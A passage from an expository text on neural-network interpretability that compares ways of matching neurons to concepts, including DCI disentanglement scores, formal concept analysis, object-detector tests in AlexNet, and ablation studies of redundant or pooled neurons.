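Even the full set of totals doesn't determine which concepts share a neuron. Suppose neuron B detected snow instead of dogs, and neuron C detected dogs and wheels. Every total would stay the same, but silencing both dog detectors would now also remove the layer's only wheel detector.

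### Identical totals, different codes

The next two tables have the same row and column totals. In the block table, the neurons form two pairs, and the neurons in each pair detect the same concepts.

| | dog | wheel | snow | grass | Concept coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | yes | yes | – | – | 2 |
| Neuron B | yes | yes | – | – | 2 |
| Neuron C | – | – | yes | yes | 2 |
| Neuron D | – | – | yes | yes | 2 |
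| Neuron coverage | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | T = 8 |

In the ring table, each neuron shares one concept with each of two others.

| | dog | wheel | snow | grass | Concept coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | yes | yes | – | – | 2 |
| Neuron B | – | yes | yes | – | 2 |
| Neuron C | – | – | yes | yes | 2 |
| Neuron D | yes | – | – | yes | 2 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | T = 8 |

A single exchange turns the block table into the ring table: neuron B responds to "snow" instead of "dog", and neuron D responds to "dog" instead of "snow". In the block table, dogs and wheels activate the same two neurons, so someone who knows only which neurons fired cannot tell a dog from a wheel. In the ring table, every concept has its own pair of neurons, and A and D firing together means "dog". The four concepts remain distinguishable after the loss of any one neuron.

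The two tables differ in the overlaps between their rows, meaning the number of concepts that both neurons in a pair detect. The six pairs of neurons have overlaps of 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0 in the block table and 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 in the ring table. Both lists add up to 4 because the column totals fix the sum of the overlaps. A concept with c detectors adds 1 to the overlap of each of its c(c − 1)/2 pairs of detectors. The average overlap therefore gives no information beyond the neuron coverages, so researchers need to know which neurons overlap.

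*HINT* gives an example from VGG-19, a real image network. It selected the ten neurons that contributed most to each concept, so every concept has a neuron coverage of ten and the overlaps are the interesting part. Neuron 445 contributed to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal", "carnivore" and "canine". These concepts are nested, so contributing to all of them doesn't indicate unrelated meanings. "Bird" and "car" also shared neurons, and a bird classifier built on the layer responded to the wheels of a car.

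### Disentanglement and completeness

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how strongly a neuron is tied to a concept. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed graded versions of both counts. They studied models that compress a picture into a short list of numbers, or units. Their pictures showed a computer-drawn teapot and varied in five known factors: two viewing angles and the amounts of red, green and blue. The factors correspond to concepts and the units to neurons.

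For each factor, Eastwood and Williams trained a predictor that could use all the units, and then measured how much it relied on each one. Let R(i, j) be the importance of unit i for predicting factor j. Dividing R(i, j) by the total of its row gives P(i, j), the share of unit i's importance that goes to factor j. Dividing it by the total of its column gives Q(i, j), the share of factor j's importance that comes from unit i. With N units and M factors, the scores are

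disentanglement of unit i = 1 + Σⱼ P(i, j) log_M P(i, j)

completeness of factor j = 1 + Σᵢ Q(i, j) log_N Q(i, j)

Each sum is the negative of an entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. Disentanglement is a graded form of concept coverage. It is 1 if a unit matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. Completeness is a graded form of neuron coverage, with a score of 1 if only one unit matters for a factor and 0 if all units matter equally. Both scores fall as the corresponding count rises. A third score, informativeness, measures how well the predictor performs, and the three form the DCI framework.

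Suppose each detector of a concept in the redundant table above has half the importance for that concept. All of neuron A's importance goes to "dog", so its disentanglement is 1. The importance for "dog" is split equally between two of the four neurons, so its completeness is 1 + 2 × ½ × log₄ ½ = 0.5. In the polysemantic table, disentanglement is 0.5 and completeness is 1. Both scores are 1 for the one-to-one table and 0.21 for the entangled table.

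When all the links are equally strong, the formulas reduce to 1 − log r(i)/log M and 1 − log c(j)/log N. The scores are then just the counts on another scale, so they can't distinguish the block table from the ring table either. Both tables score 0.5 on disentanglement and completeness. Completeness also depends on the size of the layer, so a concept with two equally important detectors scores 0.5 in a layer of four neurons and 0.89 in a layer of 512.

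Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) prove in *DCI-ES* that if there are as many units as factors and both overall scores are 1, each unit matters for exactly one factor and only one unit matters for each factor.

The choice of predictor can change the graded counts as much as a threshold changes the plain ones. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, built codes of eight units that contained exact copies of each factor. The formula gives a completeness of 0.67 for two copies and 0.33 for four. With a random forest, which averages many decision trees, they measured 0.7 and 0.4, while disentanglement stayed at 1. With lasso, a linear method that penalises large weights, completeness was 1 in both cases, because lasso keeps one copy and discards the others. This makes a redundant code look one-to-one. A detection table would count every copy, because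 it tests each neuron separately.

A model can have low completeness for a good reason. In the teapot study, the most disentangled model used three units for the horizontal viewing angle. An angle runs around a circle, so a single number representing it has to jump somewhere, whereas its sine and cosine together change smoothly. For this kind of reason, Carbonneau and colleagues consider disentanglement more important than completeness in practice. They also recommend reporting the scores for each factor, since a model that is mediocre on every factor can get the same overall score as one that fails badly on a few.

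### The objection to entropy

*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) argues that entropy is the wrong measure for a single unit. In its example with 11 factors, 0.8 of each unit's importance goes to one factor and 0.02 to each of the other ten. Most people would say such a unit represents one factor, but its entropy-based disentanglement score is only 0.6.

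The ten weak links carry a fifth of the importance but produce about four fifths of the entropy. A unit that divides its importance equally between two factors would score 0.71, so the formula ranks a plainly polysemantic unit above one with a single strong link. Counting only the links above a cut-off of 0.1 would give the expected concept coverage, two for the evenly divided unit and one for the unit with one strong link. With a cut-off of 0.01, however, the unit with one strong link would have a concept coverage of 11.

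Entropy also has an advantage over scores that use only the gap between a unit's two strongest links. Carbonneau and colleagues found that such scores can drop to zero as soon as two factors share a unit equally, so unlike entropy, they cannot distinguish sharing between two factors from sharing among all of them. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) lists the entropy formula as a strength of DCI and locates DCI's weakness in the importance values. If the many weak links are noise in those values, the low score is misleading, but if they are real, a small contribution to ten other factors may matter to someone who wants to edit the unit. Publishing the importance values with the score lets readers judge whether the weak links are real.

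A second counterexample from Sepliarskaia and colleagues concerns the overall score, which weights each unit by its share of the total importance so that inactive units hardly count. In their example with two units and two factors, one unit captures its factor well and the other captures almost nothing, yet the overall disentanglement is 0.957. Informativeness is meant to detect this kind of failure, which is a good reason not to report disentanglement alone.

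Extra units can inflate the score as well. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) built codes whose units were linear mixtures of five factors. Disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although the factors were still mixed. This matters for neural networks because a layer often has many more neurons than there are concepts on the list. The opposite error is also possible, since a code that mixes all factors evenly scores 0 even if a linear predictor can recover every factor.

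### From concepts to neurons and back

Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that studies yes-or-no tables, keeps track of which cells contain a "yes". Here, the table shows which individual inputs make which neurons fire. Endres and Földiák, in *Interpreting the Neural Code with Formal Concept Analysis*, illustrate the method with four pictures and three invented neurons.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
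|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey face | yes | yes | – |
| Monkey hand | – | yes | – |
| Human face | yes | – | – |
| Spider | – | – | yes |

Two maps connect the inputs and the neurons. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, if C is a set of inputs and S is a set of neurons, then

f(C) = all neurons that fire on every input in C

g(S) = all inputs on which every neuron in S fires

Enlarging C can only remove neurons from f(C), and enlarging S can only remove inputs from g(S). C is a subset of g(S) exactly when S is a subset of f(C), because both conditions mean that every neuron in S fires on every input in C.

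Going from a concept C to its neurons and back gives g(f(C)), the smallest set containing C that the neurons can pick out by firing together. Neuron 1 is the only neuron that fires for both face pictures, and it fires for no other picture, so these neurons can pick out "face" exactly. The only neuron that fires for the monkey hand is neuron 2, which also fires for the monkey face, so no combination of firing neurons picks out the hand alone.

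A set of inputs and a set of neurons that lead to each other in this way form a "formal concept". Ordering these pairs by their inputs gives a diagram called a concept lattice. Zhang and colleagues warn that the order comes from the neurons' responses and need not match human meanings. In the example, the set returned for "monkey hand" contains the monkey face, which is not a kind of hand, so "monkey" would be a better name for the set.

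The round trip separates the small tables that the totals could not. Assume that each picture shows one concept, and that a neuron fires on exactly the pictures whose concepts it detects. Starting from the dog pictures gives these results:

| Table | Neurons that cover "dog" | Pictures they share | Same result with one neuron fewer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | A | dog | no |
| Redundant | A, B | dog | yes |
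| Polysemantic | A | dog, wheel | no |
| Entangled | A, C, D | dog | no |
| Block | A, B | dog, wheel | yes |
| Ring | A, D | dog | no |

In the block table, "dog" and "wheel" return the same set, which Zhang and colleagues call merging. In the ring table, "dog" returns only "dog". The last column separates spare detectors from detectors that are needed together. Either neuron is enough in the redundant table, but both are needed in the ring table. No neuron in the entangled table is selective, yet the three that cover "dog" have only dog pictures in common.

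The map f accepts any neuron that fires on every instance of the concept. A neuron that fires on every input therefore covers every concept and adds one to every concept's neuron coverage. It doesn't affect the round trip, because requiring it to fire excludes nothing. Similarly, the tiger neuron that also fires on cars leads back to both tigers and cars on its own, but in a group, cars are excluded if another neuron doesn't fire on them.

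The result also depends on whether the analysis records when a neuron does not fire. *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks* (Hirth and Hanika, 2022) gives each neuron two entries, one for activations above a threshold and one for the rest. With both entries, the monkey hand can be singled out, because it is the only picture on which neuron 2 fires and neuron 1 does not. Dogs and wheels in the block table would still be indistinguishable, because the same neurons fire for both.

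Endres and Földiák applied the method to recordings from a monkey's visual cortex. In one set of 13 cells and 364 pictures, a group of three cells responded to faces in general, including human and cartoon faces. Groups of up to seven cells mostly responded to single monkey faces. Endres and Földiák took this to suggest that the monkey's brain represents its own species in finer detail. When they shuffled the pictures among the responses, the lattice kept its shape, but an observer could no longer name its groups. This check was informal, but it shows that a lattice's shape alone is not evidence of meaning.

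Larger layers make the method harder to use. N neurons can produce up to 2^N formal concepts, and the full diagrams for 12 or 13 cells were already too big for a page. The strict definition of f is also fragile. If every dog neuron misses a different one of a thousand dog pictures, f returns no neurons, and mapping that empty set back to pictures returns the whole dataset. This happens even though the neurons together carry much information about dogs.

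## One neuron for one concept

A one-to-one code would be the easiest of the four patterns to monitor or edit. How common such codes appear depends on how strictly researchers test for them.

### The strict test and the loose test

Under the strict test, a neuron matches a concept if it fires whenever the concept is present and never otherwise. For neuron i and concept j, there must be a threshold t such that

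aᵢ(x) > t exactly when input x shows concept j

where aᵢ(x) is the neuron's activation. This requires the neuron's lowest activation on inputs with the concept to exceed its highest activation on inputs without it. Precision and recall are then both 1.

A neuron can detect two different concepts only if every example of one is also an example of the other. For example, a neuron that activates at 2 on poodles, 1 on other dogs and 0 on everything else detects "poodle" at a threshold of 1.5 and "dog" at a threshold of 0.5. Several neurons can also detect the same concept, so a one-to-one code also requires that only one neuron detects each concept.

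The loose test asks for a mutual best match. The neuron must score higher on this concept than on any other, and no other neuron may score higher on the concept. Here are some invented IoU scores:

| | dog | wheel | snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Neuron B | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Neuron C | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Neuron A and "dog" are each other's best match, but their score of 0.30 falls far short of the strict test. Neuron A scores almost as high on wheels, and neuron B scores almost as high on dogs. Relying on the loose match would therefore overlook a possible second concept for neuron A and a possible second detector for dogs.

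The loose test also finds at least one mutual best match in every table (ignoring ties), even with random labels, because the table's highest score is the highest in both its row and its column. A loose match means little without a minimum score or a comparison with chance.

Some studies search only from concept to neuron. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for "entity cells", neurons in language models that each stand for one person, place or other named thing. For each of 200 entities, they measured every neuron at the last token of the name in prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump". They standardised the activations against generic prompts and scored each neuron by its squared mean activation divided by its standard deviation, which favours strong and consistent activity. The top-scoring neuron became the entity's candidate cell.

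This rule gives every entity a neuron coverage of one by construction, and it does not check whether the neuron responds to other entities. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, Japan and the Empire of Japan have the same top neuron, as do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy. No neuron can pass the strict test for both names in such a pair. The two names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers took their measurements at that word, so these neurons may partly track it. The shared word can't be the whole explanation, because Mexico and New Mexico also end in the same word but have different top neurons.

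### Object detectors in image networks

Several studies in the 2010s reported neurons in image networks that detect objects such as lamps and buses. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested this idea on 5,210 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and the two layers after it. They used about 720,000 photographs that the network had classified correctly, each with one of 1,000 class labels. Besides the strict test, they compared these measures:

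- **Precision** is the share of the neuron's 60 most activating pictures that belong to one class. An earlier study had called a neuron an object detector if this share exceeded 0.75.
- **CCMAS** (class-conditional mean activity selectivity) is (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂), where μ₁ is the neuron's mean activation on the class and μ₂ its mean on all other pictures.
- **Recall at perfect precision** is the share of the class that activates the neuron more than any picture from another class does. A score of 1 means that the neuron passes the strict test.
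- **Maximum informedness** is the highest value of recall + specificity − 1 at any threshold. Specificity is the share of other pictures that do not make the neuron fire.

No neuron passed the strict test. The highest recall at perfect precision was 0.08, for a neuron that responds to monarch butterflies. The same neuron scored 0.97 on precision and 0.90 on CCMAS, so it looks like a nearly perfect detector by those two measures.

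Gale and colleagues examined another monarch neuron in more detail:

| Measure for the monarch neuron | Result |
|---|---|
| Precision in the top 60 pictures | 0.98 |
| CCMAS | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.82 |
| Share of all monarch pictures that are in the top 60 | 0.05 (59 of 1,241) |
| Share of monarch pictures with zero activation | 0.06 (72 of 1,241) |
| Share of pictures above the best threshold that show monarchs | less than 0.01 |

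The best threshold here is the one that maximizes informedness. Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the pictures that activate the neuron above this threshold are not of monarchs. They call this the false-alarm rate, but that term usually means the share of non-monarch pictures that do so. An informedness of 0.82 limits that share to 18%. The two figures differ so much because non-monarch pictures outnumber monarch pictures by about 580 to one.

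Precision has the opposite problem, because it covers only the top 60 pictures and so doesn't measure how the neuron responds to the other 1,182 monarchs.

CCMAS compares averages, so it can overstate or understate a neuron's selectivity. A neuron that fires on only one picture scores a perfect 1 for that picture's class. A neuron that responds slightly more to every picture of one class than to any other picture passes the strict test but can score as low as 0.06. One real neuron scored 0.81 for both "maypole" and "chainsaw", but the most common class among its top pictures was "orangutan", at 14%. Across all neurons, the correlation between precision and CCMAS was only 0.38.

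Gale and colleagues also asked people to judge the neurons. For each one, a second network generated 100 pictures that strongly activate the neuron, and five or six people said whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. The instructions told them to answer no if the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture. At least 80% of them said yes for 4.3% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, 3.1% in the next layer and 59.3% in the output layer. Training assigns each output neuron to one class, so the method misses many real detectors.

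When people agreed on an object in the two hidden layers, that object matched the class of the most activating photograph only 34% of the time in one layer and 23% in the other. For one neuron, people saw dogs and the most activating photograph showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest CCMAS was "monitor".

The study then examined 49 neurons in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. At most 58 of any neuron's top 100 pictures showed buses. For one of the two VGG-16 neurons with the highest IoU, 45 of the top 100 pictures showed buses, which is 150 times the rate expected by chance. That neuron is strongly associated with buses, but it is not a reliable detector of them, because it fired on 64% of the other pictures as well as 99% of the bus pictures.

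Gale and colleagues accept that what counts as an "object detector" is partly a matter of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some threshold, the neuron fires on most pictures of the class and most of its firings are correct. Any such standard is harder to meet when each picture has only one label, because firing on an object in the background counts as a false alarm. A neuron for butterflies in general, scored against the monarch class, would also get a false alarm for every other kind of butterfly. The study is therefore good evidence against clean detectors of these 1,000 classes, but weaker evidence against detectors of concepts not on the list.

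Some other networks do have neurons that pass the strict test. Gale and colleagues describe earlier work in which small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, developed such neurons for single letters or words. These neurons appeared when the networks had to recall a series of words, but not when they learned words one at a time. This may be because overlapping patterns would blend together if a network had to hold several words at once. AlexNet handles one picture at a time, which fits this explanation, but it is also far larger than the recurrent networks, so the difference in results could come from size instead.

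### Saliency and selectivity in TabPFN

Two studies from 2026 used graded measures instead of a pass or fail. Both tested neurons in TabPFN against the diagnosis codes of emergency patients. In the first, Knauer and Rodner calculated the mutual information between each neuron and each code, which measures how much the neuron's activation reveals about whether a patient has the diagnosis. Let p(i, j) be the share of neurons with at least as much mutual information about code j as neuron i has. Then

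surprisal(i, j) = −log p(i, j)

selectivity(i, j) = surprisal(i, j) / Σ_c surprisal(i, c)

where the sum covers all the codes. Surprisal depends only on a neuron's rank, so like the loose test, it rewards the best detector of a code even if that detector is weak. With 2,304 neurons, the best one always scores log 2,304, or 7.74. One neuron with this maximum score had a selectivity of only 0.30.

For a list of C codes, Knauer and Rodner calculate the probability of a selectivity of at least s arising by chance as (1 − s)^(C−1). They multiply each p-value by 2NC to correct for testing two measures on N neurons and C codes. Surprisal can never be significant after this correction, because its smallest possible p-value is 1/N, which the correction raises to 2C. The result therefore depends only on selectivity.

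The leading neuron was significant in two of the four prediction tasks. One of these neurons was associated with congenital malformations (selectivity 0.73) and the other with transport accidents (0.62). The formula assumes that the codes are independent, but many are nested. For example, a patient with cardiogenic shock also has the broader code for shock.

The second study, *ConceptTracer*, replaced ranks with mutual information scaled to lie between 0 and 1, written Î:

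saliency(i, j) = Î(aᵢ, bⱼ)

selectivity(i, j) = saliency(i, j) / Σ_c saliency(i, c)

Here aᵢ is the list of neuron i's activations and bⱼ is the list of labels for code j. A permutation test replaced the assumption of independence:

1. Shuffle the patients' sets of diagnosis labels, keeping each patient's codes together to preserve the nesting.
2. Recalculate both measures for every pair of neuron and code, and record the highest value of each.
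3. Repeat many times. The p-value of a real score is the share of shuffles whose highest value is at least as large.
4. Combine the p-values for saliency and selectivity, with a correction for having run two tests.

Comparing each score with the highest value from a whole shuffled table limits the chance of even one false detection. Fewer than 1% of the 4,608 neurons (at most 46) were significantly salient and selective. The test is strict, especially in the task with only 352 patients, so the other neurons may still carry information about diagnoses.

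Selectivity can fall a long way as the list of concepts grows. Suppose a neuron has a saliency of 0.2 for one code and 0.01 for every other code. Its selectivity for the first code is 0.47 on a list of 24 codes but only 0.05 on a list of 354. *ConceptTracer* used 24 broad codes and 354 detailed ones, and the significant pairs did form two clusters, with higher selectivity for the broad codes. Selectivity scores are therefore comparable only between lists of similar length.

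Some individual results are plausible. For example, one neuron in the first layer followed disorders of fluid, electrolyte and acid-base balance much more closely than the related diagnosis of volume depletion. But neither of the two significant codes from the first study was among the leading results of the second. The second study therefore does not replicate the first result, but it does not refute it either, because the two studies used different versions of TabPFN and different measures.

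### Neurons that recur across models

Researchers can avoid the concept list by comparing neurons with other neurons. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied "Rosetta neurons", which respond in similar ways in independently trained models. They ran the same inputs through two models and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. Two neurons count as a Rosetta pair if each is the other's closest match.

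This search also uses the mutual-best rule, so some pairs will appear by chance. To check for this, Dravid and colleagues repeated the search on untrained networks. They found few matches, and the number did not grow consistently with network size. When they shuffled the input positions for one of two trained models, only about 20 to 100 matches remained. The matches therefore depend on what the models learned and on their responses to the same inputs.

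The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, and the vision models from 40,000 to 600,000. In both groups, the number of Rosetta neurons R grew as a power of the number of neurons N:

R = cN^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

With ten times as many neurons, a model has about three to five times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of all neurons falls to between a third and a half of what it was. Allowing looser matches increased the counts but left the exponents in a similar range. The DINOv3 family of vision models did not follow the pattern. Dravid and colleagues suspect the cause is an extra training constraint that keeps the model's internal representations close to those from earlier in training.

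Rosetta neurons were also more selective in larger models. For language models, selectivity was measured by how strongly a neuron's output favours a few tokens over the rest of the vocabulary. Average selectivity rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and stayed near zero for the others.

For vision models, GPT-5.4 judged whether the 20 pictures that most activated each neuron shared a single visual feature. As model size increased, the share of neurons that passed rose among Rosetta neurons and fell among the rest. In a separate check, GPT-5.4 was 79% accurate at predicting which new pictures would activate a neuron, compared with 50% for guessing. These judgements depend on how finely one divides concepts. Dravid and colleagues point out that a neuron responding to cats and dogs has one meaning if the concept is "mammal" and two if the concepts are species.

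### A capacity model for the shrinking share

To explain the pattern, Dravid and colleagues treat a network as able to give only a limited number of features their own neurons. They rank features by importance, with r = 1 the most important, and assume that importance falls as w_r ∝ r^(−β), with β greater than 1. They also assume that features always outnumber neurons.

Each feature has an isolation score s_r. In the neuron that represents the feature most cleanly, this is the variance due to the feature divided by the variance due to everything else. The network is assumed to choose the scores that

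maximise Σ w_r log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a noisy feature cleaner helps more than making a clean one cleaner still. At the best allocation, a little more isolation is worth the same for every feature that has any, so w_r / (1 + s_r) is constant. This gives

s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features ranked above a cutoff r₀, and 0 for the rest

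The sum of these scores grows in proportion to r₀^β. Since the budget grows in proportion to N, r₀ grows as N^(1/β). A feature counts as a Rosetta neuron if its score exceeds a fixed threshold above 1. Such a feature supplies more than half of its neuron's variance, so no two can share a neuron. The number of these features also grows as N^(1/β), more slowly than N.

For example, if β is 2 and r₀ is 100, the feature ranked 50th has a score of 3 and the one ranked 150th has a score of 0. Roughly quadrupling the number of neurons doubles r₀ to 200, which raises the 50th feature's score to 15 and the 150th's to 0.78. Much of the new capacity goes to features that were already clean, which is why Rosetta neurons become more selective while their share of all neurons shrinks.

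The model explains both trends with few assumptions, but the evidence for it is indirect. Exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 imply a β between about 1.4 and 2, but Dravid and colleagues did not check this by measuring feature importance separately. They recovered the predicted exponents in simulations, but they had built the predicted isolation scores into the simulated neurons. The simulations therefore show that the matching rule can detect such a pattern if it exists, but not that training produces it.

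### Reading, editing and the limits of a match

A neuron that matches a concept well can be used to find examples of it. Dravid and colleagues used one Rosetta neuron from the language model Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript from a collection of code in six languages. They ranked the functions by the neuron's average activation and kept the top ones until they had as much text as the collection contained in JavaScript. The F1 score was 0.98, compared with 0.09 for a non-Rosetta neuron that had also seemed to respond to JavaScript. The Rosetta neuron comes close to passing the strict test, although averaging over a whole function is easier than classifying each token, and the test included only five other languages.

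A match can also identify a neuron to try editing. In Qwen2.5-7B, Yona and colleagues multiplied the activation of the Barack Obama neuron by −3. The model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 candidate neurons, 131 passed this kind of test. Multiplying by a negative number reverses a neuron's signal rather than removing it, so the result shows that the neuron can disrupt recall but doesn't show that the model needs the neuron to recall facts.

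Yona and colleagues also tried the reverse, replacing the name in a question with "X", giving X the average representation of an entity, and activating one entity's neuron. On questions that the model could already answer with the name present, its five most likely next tokens included the start of a correct answer 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when the wrong entity's neuron was activated. They chose the strength of the activation separately for each entity, which probably inflates the success rate. The method worked much less well in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In both models, 40 neurons passed the first test, but only five of those passed the second.

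A match between a neuron and a concept does not show that the network uses the neuron to produce its output. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, found neurons in language models that respond selectively to descriptions of one of five personality traits. Changing the top 30% of neurons for a trait shifted the trait that a classifier read from the model's internal activations, with success rates above 80% for some traits. The trait that the model itself named shifted much less, and sometimes to one they had not targeted. Even this large group of selective neurons gave only limited control over the output.

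A neuron that matches a concept may not be the only one that carries it. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, re-tested a claim that a few neurons indicate when a language model is making up an answer. In Gemma 3 4B, a classifier selected between four and ten of 348,160 neurons on each of three sets of questions. The selected neurons predicted false answers well on biomedical questions, with an AUROC of 0.97. But 19 of the 22 selected neurons correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron the classifier had left out, and repeating the selection on resampled data often produced a different set.

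Cavus and colleagues then silenced nine selected neurons while the model answered trivia questions. Its accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%.

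## Many neurons for one concept

If 40 neurons in a layer detect dogs, they may be interchangeable. Or each might detect a different breed, or give a weak, noisy signal that is reliable only when the network adds up many such signals. The neuron coverage is 40 in all three cases, but the effect of losing a neuron differs.

### Copies, parts and pooled signals

In a hypothetical example with three neurons, half of the test pictures show dogs. A classifier may use only k of the neurons, but it can combine them optimally.

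If the neurons are copies, each fires on every dog picture and on no others, so the classifier is always right no matter how many neurons it uses.

If the neurons are parts, one fires on poodles, one on huskies and one on terriers, and each breed makes up a third of the dog pictures. With k neurons, the classifier recognises k/3 of the dogs and raises no false alarms:

accuracy = (1 + k/3) / 2

If the neurons are pooled signals, each one's activation is 2 units higher on average for dog pictures, but it also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the other neurons. Adding k activations multiplies the difference by k but the random variation by only √k:

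accuracy = Φ(√k)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above the mean.

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Effect of removing one of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | None |
| Parts | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.00 | Falls to 0.83, and every error is on one breed |
| Pooled signals | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 | Falls to 0.92, with more errors on all breeds |

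With a cut-off of 0.6 on accuracy, all three neurons count as dog detectors in every row.

A flat curve suggests that the neurons are copies, even if each one is a poor detector. If the three noisy neurons all had the same random variation, adding them up wouldn't improve accuracy, which would stay at 0.84 for any k.

The last column assumes that the classifier adjusts to the loss, but the later layers of a trained network have fixed weights. Suppose a later neuron adds up three copies, each with an activation of 1 on dogs, and fires if the sum exceeds 1.5. It still fires on dogs after losing one copy, but not after losing two. If it fires only above 2.5, losing any one copy stops it from firing on dogs, even though the other two still carry all the information. Experiments that add neurons to a classifier can therefore give different answers from experiments that remove neurons from a network.

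### Adding neurons to a classifier

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, compared single neurons with weighted combinations in AlexNet, using the labelled pictures from Network Dissection. For each of 682 concepts with pixel labels, they learned a weight wₖ for every neuron k in a layer. The combination marks a position as showing the concept if

σ( Σ wₖ · [aₖ > Tₖ] ) > ½

Here [aₖ > Tₖ] is 1 if the neuron's activation exceeds its threshold at that position and 0 otherwise, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. They then compared the combination's IoU on new pictures with that of the best single neuron.

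The combination did at least as well for 91.6% of concepts in the first convolutional layer and 75.7% in the last. On the simpler task of deciding whether a picture contains the concept, the share was between 85% and 90% in all five layers. In the last layer, 103 of the 133 exceptions on this task had 20 or fewer positive training examples, so overfitting is a more likely explanation than a one-to-one code.

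On average, combinations clearly outperformed single neurons, so the neurons were not just copies of each other. But part of the gain in marking positions probably comes from the 0.5% firing threshold, which limits a single neuron's score on large concepts, while several neurons firing in different places can cover more. This may be why colours needed 128 neurons to reach their best score, compared with 16 for objects and 8 for materials and parts. The simpler task used average activations without a threshold, and most kinds of concept still needed about 50 neurons, though scenes needed only about 15.

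Gurnee and colleagues studied language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained classifiers on a layer's neurons and repeatedly dropped the neurons with the smallest weights, going from 256 neurons down to 1. Larger models tended to need fewer neurons to represent programming languages and facts about people. The number needed for parts of speech and compound words changed little with model size, and the smallest models sometimes represented simple properties of the text with fewer neurons than the largest did.

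The exceptions may arise partly because a larger model can divide a concept among more specialised neurons. A small model might have one neuron for text in capitals, while a large one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and internet posts written in all capitals. The classifier then needs more neurons to detect capitals in the large model, even though that model represents the text in finer detail. Sparse autoencoders show a similar effect, known as feature splitting.

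Gurnee and colleagues found examples of both pooled signals and parts. Three neurons in one layer respond to the phrase "social security", but each also responds, sometimes more strongly, to many unrelated phrases. Adding their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. The unrelated phrases differ from neuron to neuron, so they act as noise that largely cancels out. The concept "athlete" can instead be represented by separate neurons for different sports.

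A classifier improves as k grows in both cases, so the curve alone may not distinguish them. Checking which neurons fire together helps, because only one of the sports neurons fires for each athlete, whereas all three "social security" neurons fire on the phrase.

This check fails for concepts that combine several others. A model could represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron each for "living", "female" and "plays soccer". These neurons would also fire together, and a classifier would need all three, but each would have its own clear meaning.

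Like lasso, a sparse classifier may keep one copy of a neuron and drop the others. Researchers can look for the dropped copies by removing the selected neurons and retraining the classifier.

Another option is to choose the neurons at random. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) found that many random subsets of a layer, if large enough, did about as well as the whole layer on a range of tasks. In one image network, which had been through adversarial training to make it harder to fool, a random 10% of a layer's neurons gave a representation more than 90% similar to the full one. The amount of redundancy depended on the training method and the task. (The layer's activation spectrum, which shows how variance is spread over different directions, gives another measure of redundancy.)

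Such results are compatible with either copies scattered through the layer or pooled signals. Nine of the invented noisy neurons are enough for an accuracy of 0.999, so a layer with 90 of them could lose any 81 and still reach that accuracy. A pooled code with enough neurons is therefore redundant too, even though none of its neurons is a good detector.

### Removing neurons from a network

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested which neurons a network needs for recognising scenes. They set each of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 to zero in turn and measured how well the network could still tell one scene class from all the others. They then removed the most important neurons together, without retraining. These are the results for "ski resort":

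| Neurons left in the layer | Accuracy for "ski resort" (chance is 50%) | Accuracy across all 365 classes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the top 4 | 64.0% | not given |
| All except the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other classes gave similar results. Removing a class's top 20 neurons lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 percentage points.

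The top four neurons for "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, so they look more like detectors for parts of the scene than copies of one another. Ranking neurons by their individual effect could miss copies, because removing one copy may change nothing. But if the other 492 neurons included important copies, removing all of them should have done more damage, so the network evidently has little backup for the top 20. Those 492 neurons may still contain information about ski resorts that the later layers don't use. Training a new classifier on them could reveal it.

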